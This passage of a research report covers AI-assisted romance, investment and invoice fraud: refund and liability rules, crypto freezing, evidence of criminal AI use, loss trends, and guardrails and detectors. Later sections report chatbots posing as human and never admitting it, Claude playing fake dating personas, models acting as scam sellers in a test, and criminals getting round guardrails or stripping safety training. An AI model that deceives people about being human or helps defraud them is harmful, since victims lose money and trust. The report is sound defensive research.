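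If the duty caused all of the £39 million rise in international fraud, the net fall in losses would be £34 million a year, less than the policy costs firms. That is a pessimistic reading, because the international figures are based on claim dates and include some payments from before the duty, and because fraud might have grown without the duty.

Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million over the same two years. They had been growing since early 2023, and Frontier's total already includes many of them, so they reduce its estimate much less. But they show a gap in the refund duty. A romance-baiting victim who transfers money to her own exchange account has paid herself, so the refund rules normally don't cover the loss, even if she sends the coins to a fraudster minutes later.

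In Singapore, some fraud has moved away from electronic payments. Police report that scammers tell victims to hand a courier cash, gold, luxury watches, or their bank card and PIN. This avoids transfer checks, but the courier has to meet the victim in person, which is harder to arrange from abroad than sending a wallet address. Business email compromise losses nearly tripled to S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026, while total scam losses fell by 17.9 per cent. There were only 262 business email compromise cases, so a few large thefts could explain much of the rise.

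### Making phone companies and platforms pay

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, makes a bank pay for a customer's phishing loss if the bank failed in its duties. If the bank met its duties but the phone company did not, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer gets nothing under the framework, according to the regulator IMDA. The framework leaves out most of the frauds relevant here because it does not cover payments that victims make themselves, which account for 80.8 per cent of reported scams in Singapore.

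Australia will require banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect, report and respond to scams. Most of these obligations will apply from 31 March 2027, according to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework* page. Penalties can reach A$50 million per breach, and victims can sue for damages. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that draft rules from May 2026 would also make refunds automatic for verified losses below A$3,000. That would help many victims of small frauds, but give banks less reason to worry about the largest ones, where refunds would depend on proving a breach. The Australian National Audit Office found 15 major delays in the preparations as of March 2026, and there are no results to measure yet.

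EU negotiators agreed on new payment rules in November 2025. Banks will have to check payees' names on all credit transfers and bear the loss if the check fails, according to the law firm Linklaters. They must also refund customers in full when a fraudster posed as their bank, if the customer tells the bank and the police. RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users* adds that receiving firms must freeze suspicious payments, and that platforms become liable if they leave up fraudulent content after someone has reported it. Platforms may then have to repay the bank that refunded the victim. Romance fraud victims would not qualify for the impersonation refund, since the fraudster never claimed to be their bank.

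In April 2026, Clifford Chance expected most of the rules to apply from about the first half of 2028, and the name check and its liability provisions to apply six months later (*Impact of PSD3*, 2026).

Charging platforms for fraud could reduce it before victims become attached to the fraudster, which no payment control can do. In Singapore, 89 per cent of scams begin online. Platforms may respond by removing more accounts and advertisements that belong to honest users, and fraudsters may move to services that the rules do not cover.

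### Freezing cryptocurrency

Nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer, but companies can sometimes stop the coins from moving further. An exchange can freeze a customer's account. The companies that issue Tether and USD Coin, two tokens tied to the dollar, can freeze them in any wallet. In the first half of 2026, these two tokens made up about 80 per cent of the S$65.5 million in cryptocurrency that scammers took from victims in Singapore.

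Police and companies froze a much smaller share of cryptocurrency losses than of other losses. They froze a little over S$8 million in cryptocurrency, equal to about 12 per cent of cryptocurrency losses, and S$89.7 million in ordinary currency, equal to about 26 per cent of other losses. The comparison is rough because some victims pay by bank transfer and the fraud network then buys cryptocurrency with the money.

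Cryptocurrency losses in Singapore fell by 43 per cent in a year. The police suggest that their new tracing team and public warnings may have contributed. Some victims may instead have switched to paying in cash and gold, and the police figures cannot separate the two explanations. Honest exchange customers also face problems such as frozen accounts and questions about their transfers, which the police brief does not quantify.

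### When it matters who did the persuading

A bank can stop a £9,000 payment from a pensioner's savings to a three-week-old account without knowing whether a person or a chatbot wrote to her. The payment looks the same either way, and the account is equally useless to the fraudster once the bank closes it. This is the main advantage of payment controls over tools that try to recognise AI-written messages or cloned voices.

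Cheap persuasion still makes it harder for banks to wipe out a fraud's profit. In the invented campaign, the fraudster with the outlandish story earned $60,000 after the launderer's share and spent $20,000 on conversations, so banks would have to stop two thirds of his victims' payments to leave him with no profit. The fraudster with the believable story earned $108,000 and spent $10,000 on conversations at 20 cents each, so banks would have to stop about 91 per cent of his victims' payments.

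That calculation assumes that a blocked payment costs him only the payment. If he also loses a mule account that cost him $1,000 each time, stopping about half of the payments would be enough. Banks therefore hurt him more by closing the receiving account than by only blocking the payment, which is a good argument for charging the receiving bank half of the refund.

Controls that depend on the customer's answers are more vulnerable to better persuasion. Banks are much better at stopping payments that customers did not make than payments they were tricked into making. Payment Expert (2026) reports that the British industry prevented £1.68 billion of fraud in 2025, or 70p in every £1 attempted. That ratio fits only if it excludes the £576.4 million that victims sent to fraudsters. Including that money lowers the figure to about 57p.

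When a victim insists on paying, some British firms have specialist staff call her to "break the spell". In an April 2026 operation with cryptocurrency exchanges, the Singapore Police Force (2026) contacted victims by phone or in person more than 90 times. These conversations take skilled people a long time, while a fraudster's chatbot can reassure the victim again that evening for a few cents.

Singapore also allows the police to overrule the victim. Since 1 July 2025, the Protection from Scams Act has let them order banks to restrict the accounts of someone they believe will send money to a scammer. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* reports that the order is a last resort, lasts 30 days and can be renewed up to five times, and that the account holder can still access money for living expenses. Police had issued only 18 orders by June 2026, compared with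 16,821 scam cases in the first half of that year.

Restriction orders are a serious burden on the individual, because an adult who has committed no crime loses control of her own money. *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) records a question from a member of parliament about gentler versions, such as transaction limits, that would spare victims from applying for each withdrawal.

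Mothership (2026) describes a 75-year-old woman who believed she was helping Elon Musk save his business. She sent about S$600,000 over three to four years and stopped only when the police issued an order. An order can last about six months, including all renewals.

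## How far fraud groups have adopted AI, and what it has done to losses

Banks see the fraudulent payment but seldom learn whether AI wrote the messages that led to it. Evidence on how many fraudsters use AI therefore comes from criminals' discussions, accounts that AI companies ban, and police surveys. The impressions these sources give range from hardly any change to AI playing a part in more than half of all cybercrime.

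### What criminals discuss on forums

Hughes and colleagues searched an archive of more than 100 million posts on cybercrime forums and chat channels for words such as "GPT" and "Claude". They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025, and read 3,202 of them closely. They also used software to sort the threads by subject. None of the 11 subjects concerning AI drew more than 100 new threads in any month, but this is probably an undercount because the software failed to classify 44 per cent of the threads on six boards devoted to AI.

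Most people who reported success with AI could already program, and they used it to save time on routine code, often for lawful jobs. Beginners gained little because they could not find the mistakes in a chatbot's code, and copying a ready-made script was easier. Sellers advertised "dark" chatbots supposedly built for crime, but one group of developers eventually admitted that theirs did nothing a mainstream chatbot couldn't do once someone got around its restrictions.

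Forum members used AI most in schemes that were already automated and earned little per item, such as e-books, networks of fake social media accounts, and web pages filled with text to collect advertising money. Even in these schemes, they had to edit a lot by hand.

The closest activity to romance fraud was selling sexual chat and pictures under a false identity. Some sellers let a chatbot answer customers, although others warned that a complicated question would expose it. One said he answered messages in a cloned voice and, rarely, made face-swapped video calls. Others complained that customers now got their romance directly from chatbots or had become suspicious of everyone. They advised a man who worked with a real woman to advertise that she was real and charge more. The fishing model of phishing would predict roughly this once everyone can send messages cheaply.

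Hughes and colleagues compare these findings with two possible futures. In the first, which they call the "Stand-Alone Complex" after a science-fiction series, someone packages a whole gang's work into software and sells it, so that one buyer can run a crime for a steady income. Buyers would then compete for whatever the software could not supply, such as payment accounts. In the second, "vibercrime", chatbots help criminals with code and routine administration. More beginners join in and skilled criminals get more done, but they organise their business much as before. The researchers conclude that even vibercrime may overstate what had happened by the end of 2025.

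The researchers' best argument is that they found no market for agents that could run servers, manage infected computers or cash out. Forum members usually sell criminal tools that work or write guides to them, so this is good evidence that specialised criminal agents were rare. It is weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots, because criminals can get ChatGPT without going through a forum. Forum members who asked for AI-driven bots were generally told to use the AI companies' own products.

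The researchers used a language model to find discussions of AI-assisted coding and hacking, which made up about four fifths of the threads they read closely. They found that these threads gave a misleading picture of everyday use and corrected for this with random samples. One of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions. Even so, they say their data offer little direct insight into fraud against companies or into professional fraud groups.

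That limitation is serious for West Africa. Anyone can join the forums in the archive, but a Yahoo Boy who gets his formats from a friend in the same flat has no reason to post on one. The London invoice fraudsters also knew each other in person. Some of the trade in AI tools happens outside forums too. Frank on Fraud's *How ChatGPT Helps Scammers Execute Killer Fraud Schemes* (2025) describes a Telegram channel with over 131,000 members where scammers asked an AI for replies and altered pictures. In one exchange, an elderly man did not want to move to California and burden his daughter, and the AI wrote a reply about his "deep fatherly love". The blog connects the channel with romance-baiting, so the channel's users may have more in common with compound workers than with Yahoo Boys. Many members may also have been watching without taking part.

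### What AI companies catch

AI companies can read what fraudsters ask their models to do. In the three months before October 2025, OpenAI banned scam networks that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. According to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), most of them used ChatGPT to translate, write messages and produce material for fake investment firms. A centre in Myanmar also used it for office work, such as making schedules, keeping accounts and assigning desks and dormitory beds. Some of its operators asked ChatGPT about the criminal penalties for online scams.

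The Nigerian operation asked ChatGPT for step-by-step advice on using social media advertisements to reach wealthy people in Latin America, and to check those advertisements against a platform's published rules. This is some of the most direct evidence that a West African group has used AI to approach people outside its usual markets, but it is one operation, and OpenAI does not report whether anyone paid.

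One Cambodian fraud group used AI to stage a group chat in English. A target who joined saw half a dozen investors discussing their profits with an expert. The scammers had written all the parts in Chinese and translated the conversation in one block. Before AI translation, they would have needed somebody who could write several convincing characters in English.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) concluded from such cases that the banned groups were adding AI to their existing ways of working. A few months later, the company's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a more automated operation, a Cambodian network that ran a fake dating agency aimed at young Indonesian men. Its operators wrote some messages by prompting ChatGPT themselves and left others to an automatic chatbot, a combination that OpenAI called unusual.

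In the most automated case so far, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps for American users. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the studio used Anthropic's model Claude both to build the apps and to play the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 messages per person, or nearly seven a day.

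The studio kept human workers for live video calls and for following customers back on social media, which reassured people who were becoming suspicious. The apps showed roughly one real person for every three AI characters. A second, smaller model suggested three replies to each message, and the worker tapped one.

The studio sent 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or about 169,000 a day. An operator who keeps up 30 conversations and sends 50 messages a day in each writes 1,500 a day, so the studio would have needed about 112 operators working every day to do the same by hand.

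Customers had a limited number of messages and bought more with in-app coins. The studio therefore collected many small payments and, unlike a romance fraudster, did not need operators to persuade anyone to hand over their savings. It also needed no money mules to receive the payments. It sent some of them to outside payment companies through a feature that it could hide while Apple and Google reviewed the apps. This avoided the two stages that are hardest to automate, demanding a large sum and cashing out. If other groups copy the method, the first frauds to run mainly on software may be ones that take small amounts from many people.

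The companies selected these cases for publication. Anthropic describes its published examples as the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025 for violations of every kind, so a handful of published frauds is weak evidence of how common fraud is. Each company also sees misuse only of its own models, and only by the users it catches. Both have a commercial interest in appearing vigilant.

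OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. These figures imply that scammers use it at least several hundred thousand times a month. However, one fraud can involve thousands of messages, so the number of victims cannot be inferred from this.

### INTERPOL's "more than half"

The highest estimate comes from INTERPOL (2026), which announced in August that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa". Press accounts repeated the figure with stronger or weaker verbs. *AI Fuels 55% of African Cybercrimes as Losses Top $480 Million* (2026), by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, describes AI as both "powering" and "contributing to" these crimes. It also says that 26 countries took part in the survey, whereas INTERPOL's own report gives 36 of the 49 it asked.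 The response rate was highest in West Africa, at 94 per cent, compared with 56 per cent in East Africa.

INTERPOL does not explain in its announcement how an officer would decide that AI had enabled a crime. A scammer who has a chatbot correct his spelling and one who has it run the whole conversation could both count. Officers usually learn of a case from the victim, and almost nobody in Gressel and colleagues' texting experiment recognised the chatbot at the time. INTERPOL checked the survey against data from security companies, which can reveal patterns in emails and malicious software but not whether a person or a chatbot wrote a romance fraudster's messages.

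The figure also covers cybercrime in general. Online scams made up 17 per cent of the cases that countries reported for 2025, identity theft and financial fraud 14 per cent, and BEC 10 per cent. The rest included ransomware, data breaches, harassment and attacks on infrastructure. The share of frauds in which AI played a part could therefore be much higher or lower than 55 per cent.

### Why the measures disagree

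| Evidence | What it covers | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Discussions on open forums to December 2025 | Little change outside schemes that were already automated | Closed groups and people who never post |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Accounts the companies caught in 2025 and 2026 | Mostly translation and writing, with a few largely automated operations | Rival models, models that criminals run themselves, and users who escaped notice |
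| INTERPOL | Cybercrime reported in Africa in 2025 | AI "enabling" 55 per cent | Unreported crimes, and how much the AI mattered |
| Gressel and colleagues | 34 insiders from scam compounds | All used ChatGPT in their daily work | Groups outside South-East Asia |
| Researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere | Spam and BEC emails up to April 2025 | AI wrote at least 51 per cent of spam and about 14 per cent of BEC | Whether the emails earned more |

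Much of the disagreement disappears if fraud groups' use of AI is treated separately from changes in how they work and what they earn. Suppose an operator in Lagos asks ChatGPT to improve his English before he sends each message. Police who knew this might record the fraud as AI-enabled. OpenAI would report it only if it caught him, and Hughes and colleagues would hear of him only if he posted about it. If he works with the same partners, uses the same mules and earns about the same, all three accounts of him are correct. The evidence is consistent with very wide use of AI and, at least until the end of 2025, little reorganisation.

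Timing explains some of the remaining difference. The forum archive stops in December 2025, while the dating network was active in April 2026. Models became much better and cheaper in 2026, so the forum study is a better guide to the first three years after ChatGPT than to the present.

### Whether fraud groups are getting smaller

A network that adopts AI could dismiss operators, or it could keep them and pursue more victims. It could also lose business to individuals who no longer need a network. The outcome depends largely on its supply of accounts for receiving payments. Suppose a network has ten operators who each keep up 50 conversations, and one conversation in a hundred ends in a payment each month. The network gets five payments a month. If software lets each operator handle 500 conversations but the accounts can still receive only five payments, the network needs only one operator.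 If the accounts can receive 50, it needs all ten.

The dating network is the clearest evidence that software can replace operators, since it did the work of around a hundred people. But it was an app company, and nobody has shown that it ever employed that many people and then laid them off.

The compounds for which there is recent evidence are still hiring. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably in or near the Cambodian border town of Poipet, that used ChatGPT for romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation frauds. It also used ChatGPT to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs, offering flights, meals and work permits. Other users kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. So a group already using AI to write to victims still wanted more people to do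 the writing. That fits the earlier cost estimates, in which a worker's pay is small compared with what the worker brings in. By its members' own account, the network may have dealt with only hundreds of targets, and OpenAI could not verify the targets' losses.

There is little evidence of fraudsters succeeding alone with AI. On the forums, beginners mostly failed to make money from AI tools, and one member estimated that 4,995 out of 5,000 people who tried to copy a particular AI influencer scheme would fail. But beginners can now rent tools they couldn't build themselves. Anthropic (2025) reports a 2025 case in which someone ran a Telegram bot that wrote dating-app messages for other scammers. Someone who rents such a bot and hires a launderer can run a romance fraud without belonging to a group in the usual sense, although they still depend on at least two other people.

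Anthropic's hacking cases show agents carrying out longer sequences of work. In one, a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, broke into a software supplier. The affiliate then took login credentials for more than 40 of the supplier's corporate customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Invoice fraud starts with the same kind of access, and agents could also search victims' mailboxes. None of these published cases shows an agent going on to change an invoice, collect the payment and launder it.

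No one has published a count of group sizes over time. The UN's figure for South-East Asia's scam operations is a single estimate, and police count only the people they find in raids. Shrinking groups would be even harder to detect in West Africa, because most groups there are already small and loosely organised. A Yahoo Boy might stop asking a friend with better English to check his messages, or a girlfriend to make a call. Court files could eventually help if researchers compared the number of victims per operator in cases from before and after 2023.

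The evidence so far best supports the middle possibility, that roughly the same operators are reaching more people. If so, there should be more victims, and losses should rise unless banks and police stop a larger share of payments.

### American losses

Losses reported in the United States have risen a great deal. The table gives figures from the annual reports of IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, for the three types of fraud closest to those West African groups specialise in. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022.

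| Year | Investment fraud | BEC | Romance fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $1.5 billion | $2.4 billion | $956 million |
| 2022 | $3.3 billion | $2.7 billion | $736 million |
| 2023 | $4.6 billion | $2.9 billion | $652 million |
| 2024 | $6.6 billion | $2.8 billion | $672 million |
| 2025 | $8.6 billion | $3.0 billion | $929 million |

Investment fraud grew fastest before language models could have had much effect, more than doubling between 2021 and 2022. It has since grown by 30 to 45 per cent a year. BEC, the fraud one might expect better writing to help most, rose by only about 11 per cent in the three years after 2022, roughly in line with inflation. This is consistent with the London case, in which a genuine invoice persuaded companies despite the fraudster's poor English.

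The trend in romance fraud losses fits an AI explanation better. Losses fell after 2021, hardly moved in 2024 and then jumped by 38 per cent in 2025, by which time cheap models could hold long conversations and Yahoo Boys were sending AI-made videos. But this is only one year's increase, and it returned losses to about their 2021 level. The FBI may also record romance-baiting, in which a fake lover persuades the victim to invest, as investment fraud, so part of the earlier fall could reflect fraudsters moving to that scam.

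Other things changed in the same years, including how victims paid. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $5.6 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2023 and $9.3 billion in 2024. This $3.7 billion increase was about 90 per cent of the rise in all reported losses. AI may have helped to persuade many of those victims, but the payment method explains at least as well why they could lose so much.

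Scam compounds had also expanded from about 2020, when the pandemic emptied the region's casinos and left their owners with buildings to fill. The compounds' captive workers made it cheaper to talk to victims before language models did. Instant payments, which leave a bank little time to recall money, also became more common in the United States, where the central bank opened an instant service in July 2023. Britain has had instant payments since 2008, so they do little to explain recent changes there.

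The FBI has begun to count complaints that mention AI, but the count depends on whether victims suspected its use, so it cannot show how much money AI has cost people.

### What victims do not report

Consumers reported $12.5 billion in fraud losses to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2024, a quarter more than in 2023. The number of fraud reports stayed at about 2.6 million, but the share of people reporting fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27 to 38 per cent. Scammers may have become more persuasive. People who receive a scam message but lose nothing may also have become less likely to report it, which would raise the share even if the frauds had not changed.

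Most fraud victims do not report their losses. The FTC estimated that true losses in 2023 were between $23.7 billion and $158.3 billion, depending on its assumptions about unreported fraud. That range is wide enough to hide a 50% increase in losses caused by AI. News coverage of AI scams may also have changed reporting by making victims less ashamed to come forward.

The evidence from Africa is weaker still. INTERPOL reports that cybercrime losses there rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and attributes this mainly to AI-assisted scams, stolen passwords and automated deception. The number of identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. That works out to about $5,500 per victim in both years, so nearly all of the increase in losses came from the larger number of victims.

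The "doubling" probably compares the cases that police uncovered in two operations, the second of which was larger, rather than two years of losses across Africa. This is a simpler explanation than the same operators reaching more people, although the figures would fit that too. Operation Serengeti, a police operation in 19 African countries in late 2024, found more than 35,000 victims and nearly $193 million in losses, according to INTERPOL. Its successor in 2025 identified nearly 88,000 victims. INTERPOL's report also cites an estimate of at least $5 billion in damage in 2025, ten times the losses reported for that year.

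### Different countries, different trends

Fraudsters who target Britain, Singapore and the United States can use much the same AI, yet losses in these countries have not moved together. Total scam losses in Singapore fell in the first half of 2026. British losses have recently risen or fallen depending on whether they are counted by the date a claim closed or the date of payment, and a choice that can reverse the trend could easily hide an effect of AI.

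AI may have increased the number of people who try to pay a fraudster while banks stopped a larger share of the payments, so the falls in losses do not show that AI has been harmless. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know how many people were talking to fraudsters, how many tried to pay and how many payments went through. Loss statistics cover only the payments that went through, and only those that victims report.

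### Deloitte's forecast for 2027

The consultancy Deloitte predicted in 2024 that generative AI could help raise American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027, which it described as growth of 32 per cent a year. Its 2023 figure is close to the FBI's total of $12.5 billion for that year, so the FBI's later totals are a reasonable test of the prediction.

Those totals were $16.6 billion in 2024 and almost $21 billion in 2025. Growth of 32 per cent a year from Deloitte's starting point would give $21.4 billion by 2025, so the forecast has been close so far. But growth slowed from about 33 per cent in 2024 to 26 per cent in 2025, and losses would now have to grow by 38 per cent in both 2026 and 2027 to reach the forecast $40 billion. If they keep growing by 26 per cent a year, they will reach about $33 billion in 2027.

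If losses reach the roughly $40 billion Deloitte forecast for 2027, that would not confirm its explanation that AI drove the increase. The FBI's figure includes frauds of every kind, and its growth from 2023 to 2024 came almost entirely from complaints involving cryptocurrency. Losses had already risen from $6.9 billion in 2021 to $12.5 billion in 2023, or about 35 per cent a year. A forecast made in 2023 that ignored AI and extended that growth would also have put losses at about $40 billion or more in 2027.

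## Model safeguards, scam filters and detectors

The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT can hinder fraudsters by training models to refuse harmful requests, filtering text and banning accounts. These safeguards work best when a single message makes the user's purpose clear, which rarely happens in romance fraud. An operator may ask for a Portuguese translation of "how was your shift?" or a kind reply to a widow whose dog has died, and honest people make the same requests.

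Fraudulent intent becomes visible only when someone compares many messages. One account courting forty people under six names looks suspicious, as do several accounts using the same invented lawyer. An operator who splits his work between two AI companies leaves each with only part of the record. *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (Schneier, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a Cambodian network it banned, whose users told different stories but shared an "underlying pattern of deceptive behavior". Looking for such patterns also means examining the private conversations of honest customers.

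### Asking a chatbot whether it is human

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a suspicious target could expose a chatbot by questioning it. They gave the persona from their texting experiment to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with instructions to pose as human. They asked each model five questions, 20 times each, ranging from "Are you a bot?" to a complaint that deceiving people with AI is unethical. None of the 300 replies disclosed that the sender was an AI.

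The companies expected their models to be honest about being AI, but in 2025 a customer's instruction overrode this. Enforced disclosure would make a fully automated courtship harder, but it would do little to stop an operator who copies ChatGPT's suggestions into WhatsApp, because he can answer the question himself when asked if he is an AI. Gressel and colleagues also suggest that users set their partners tasks that people do better than language models, such as certain kinds of counting, though better models will pass more of these tasks.

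### Filters that check one message at a time

The researchers could not ethically send real victims' chats to outside companies, so they had a language model write 250 romance-baiting dialogues. Each covered seven days of first contact and trust-building, with 30 to 50 turns a day. Human experts checked two fifths of the dialogues. The researchers then ran three moderation tools over every message and counted a dialogue as flagged by a tool if any of its messages triggered that tool.

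| Dialogues (250 of each) | Meta's Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's moderation tool | Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online-shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The tools correctly detected none of the 250 romance-baiting dialogues, because every flag they raised on one was a mistake. OpenAI's tool, for example, classed some affectionate teasing as harassment. OpenAI and Google designed their tools mainly to find abusive language, which explains why they also missed the tax scams. Llama Guard has a category for non-violent crime, and the tax scams were full of threats and urgency.

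The 18.8 per cent figure results from a filter checking a long chat one message at a time. A dialogue has about 280 turns, so wrongly flagging one turn in 1,350 is enough to flag nearly a fifth of the dialogues. Mistakes add up over the chat, and the filter still misses patterns that span several messages. The dialogues were synthetic and stopped before the demand for money, which is the easiest part to recognise, and all three tools are now old.

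### Ten newer models as sellers

In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026), of the security company F-Secure, tested newer models on a smaller fraud, in which a seller offers free furniture, takes a delivery fee and never delivers. Each of ten models played the seller in 120 chats, with the same model playing the buyer. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 chats.

| Model | Type | Chats in which the buyer paid in advance (of 120) | Most common reason the buyer did not |
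|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight | 104 | Buyer walked away |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 102 | Seller accepted payment on delivery |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 99 | Seller refused to play or warned the buyer |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Open-weight | 92 | Buyer walked away |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | Closed | 90 | Seller accepted payment on delivery |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Open-weight | 89 | Buyer walked away |
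| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | 78 | Seller accepted payment on delivery |
| Muse Spark Open | Open-weight | 58 | Seller warned the buyer |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 25 | Seller accepted payment on delivery |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 0 | Seller refused to play |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while only the developer and its partners can run a closed one. The open-weight models collected a payment in 76 per cent of chats and the closed ones in 40 per cent. But a fraudster needs only one model that complies, so Grok's perfect record of resistance protects few people. Partial resistance barely affects the fraudster's costs. Running both sides of the chat cost under half a cent per payment with the cheapest models and about 13 cents with Opus, compared with a fee of $35 or $70.

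Squire's instructions told the model playing the seller to collect the fee in advance and discourage the buyer from picking up the furniture. They never mentioned a scam or said the furniture did not exist, and an honest seller might give a model similar instructions. In 472 chats the seller's reasoning or messages still identified a possible scam, and in 133 of those the buyer paid anyway. In one of them, Sonnet's reasoning included "I do intend to deliver". Squire argues that models should consider what the other person could lose, not whether they are being honest themselves. Accepting payment on delivery, as Opus usually did, follows that principle. It takes away all of a fraudster's income and is little trouble for an honest seller.

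The 61 per cent figure is not an estimate of how many people would pay, because the buyers were programs given the goal of getting the furniture and the information that they were in a simulation. The same model also played both seller and buyer, so it is unclear how far the result reflects a persuasive seller or a gullible buyer.

### Advice on how to commit fraud

Models are more cautious when someone asks them for criminal advice. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put sequences of 12 questions about romance scams, impersonating executives and identity theft to 14 models. Only 5.6 per cent of answers contained ready-to-use material, but the share was 22.5 per cent for the two models whose safety training had been deliberately removed.

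Models gave more help with questions that had an innocent explanation than with openly criminal ones, by an average of 0.86 points on a six-point scale where 1 means no help. Openly criminal questions about identity theft got almost no help, with an average score of 1.17. Those about romance fraud scored 1.46, and Mai and colleagues suggest that the line between legitimate and harmful requests is less clear in romance fraud.

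These results are reassuring about advice, which many Yahoo Boys can get from friends, but not about the work of answering victims, which Squire's sellers provided. Mai and colleagues also did not test any model released after 2025.

### How long guardrails delay a fraudster

The best evidence that guardrails hinder criminals comes from the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied. From late 2024, users complained that ways round the restrictions were hard to find and usually stopped working within a few days or a week. Some turned to open-weight models on their own computers, where such methods keep working because the developer cannot update the model to block them. They found these models slower and much less useful, and the hardware expensive.

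Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails add enough cost and trouble to keep many schemes from growing, though they do not stop a determined attacker. They suggest tracking the price people charge for getting round guardrails, since a rise would be a sign that the guardrails are working. Their evidence is probably weakest for romance fraud, because a fraudster can get a sympathetic reply, unlike malicious code, simply by asking for it.

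Open-weight models have also been catching up with closed ones. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put their general lag at four to eight months in December 2025, while *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate of six months to a year. On hacking tasks, the lag fell from between six and ten months through most of 2025 to between four and seven months in 2026, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On one test of computer work listed in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), DeepSeek reports that an open-weight model scored 90.6 per cent, compared with 89.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5, though developers run the test in different ways.

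None of these comparisons measures friendly conversation, but a fraudster doesn't need the newest model for that. The chatbot in the texting experiment did well with a model from early 2025. Even if open-weight models were a full year behind, they would have caught up with it by early 2026, just after the forum archive ends. The weakness of open models therefore probably no longer protects people from fraudsters who build trust by text.

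Once a model's files are public, AISI explains, its developer cannot monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and people who have the files can often undo its training to refuse. Hardware costs are a smaller obstacle than they were for the forum users, because companies now rent out access to open-weight models, as Squire's experiment shows. Those companies could check for fraud, but a fraudster can choose one that doesn't.

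### Warnings on the victim's phone

Defenders can also use language models to warn potential victims. Google's Scam Detection monitors phone calls and alerts the user if the caller talks in ways common in fraud. According to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, it works on Pixel phones in 12 countries and on Samsung's Galaxy S26 series in the United States. The analysis runs on the phone, which does not store the conversation. Google counts more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month across all its Android protections, but that total includes ordinary spam, so it is a poor measure of how much fraud they prevent.

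Google warns in its help page *Use Scam Detection* that the feature is "not 100% accurate", but gives no error rate. Users must switch it on, and it never runs on calls with their contacts. This exemption protects privacy and avoids false alarms about relatives, but a romance fraud victim has probably saved the scammer as a contact.

The Google Messages texting app now scans for the gradual manipulation used in romance-baiting on some newer phones in the United States, Canada and Britain. Gressel and colleagues found that operators move promising targets to encrypted apps early, partly to escape the checks on the platform where they met. A detector built into one app can't check messages after the conversation moves to another.

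Timing is another problem for phone detectors. *One Size Fits All?* (2025) reports that earlier work found a trade-off between accuracy and speed, and that language models missed many scams. The software tested in *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) made useful predictions before a call ended, but the calls were scripted and computer-generated. The researchers did not measure how soon warnings came after the deception began, and they advise against blocking calls automatically.

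Guardrails can also hinder defenders. *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (2026) reports a test on 100 calls in which models did worse with recordings than with transcripts. This was mainly because content filters refused to process recordings with swearing, threats or callers posing as police, all of which are common in real scam calls.

### Detectors that follow a whole conversation

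A detector that keeps track of earlier messages can flag a new friend whose stated age has changed, or investment advice that follows three weeks of flattery. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes one built from open-weight models. The detector writes a summary after the first three messages and updates it every two to five messages, depending on how suspicious the chat looks. It detected all 83 romance frauds in one public collection and correctly classified 97.8 per cent of a mixed set of 278 conversations. It wrongly flagged 5 of 76 harmless chats that resembled scams (6.6 per cent).

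Suppose a messaging service runs this detector on a million conversations with new contacts, of which 1,000 are scams, and it catches every scam. At the same false-alarm rate, it would also flag about 65,700 harmless conversations, so more than 98 per cent of its warnings would be wrong. The rate should be lower in practice, because most ordinary chats look less like scams than those 76 did. But even at 1 per cent, there would be about 10,000 false warnings, ten for every real one. The rate would have to fall to 0.1 per cent for half the warnings to be right. At 1 per cent, a user who makes 50 new contacts a year would see a false warning only about once every two years, which is easy to tolerate. But because most warnings would be false, she would still have reason to dismiss a real one.

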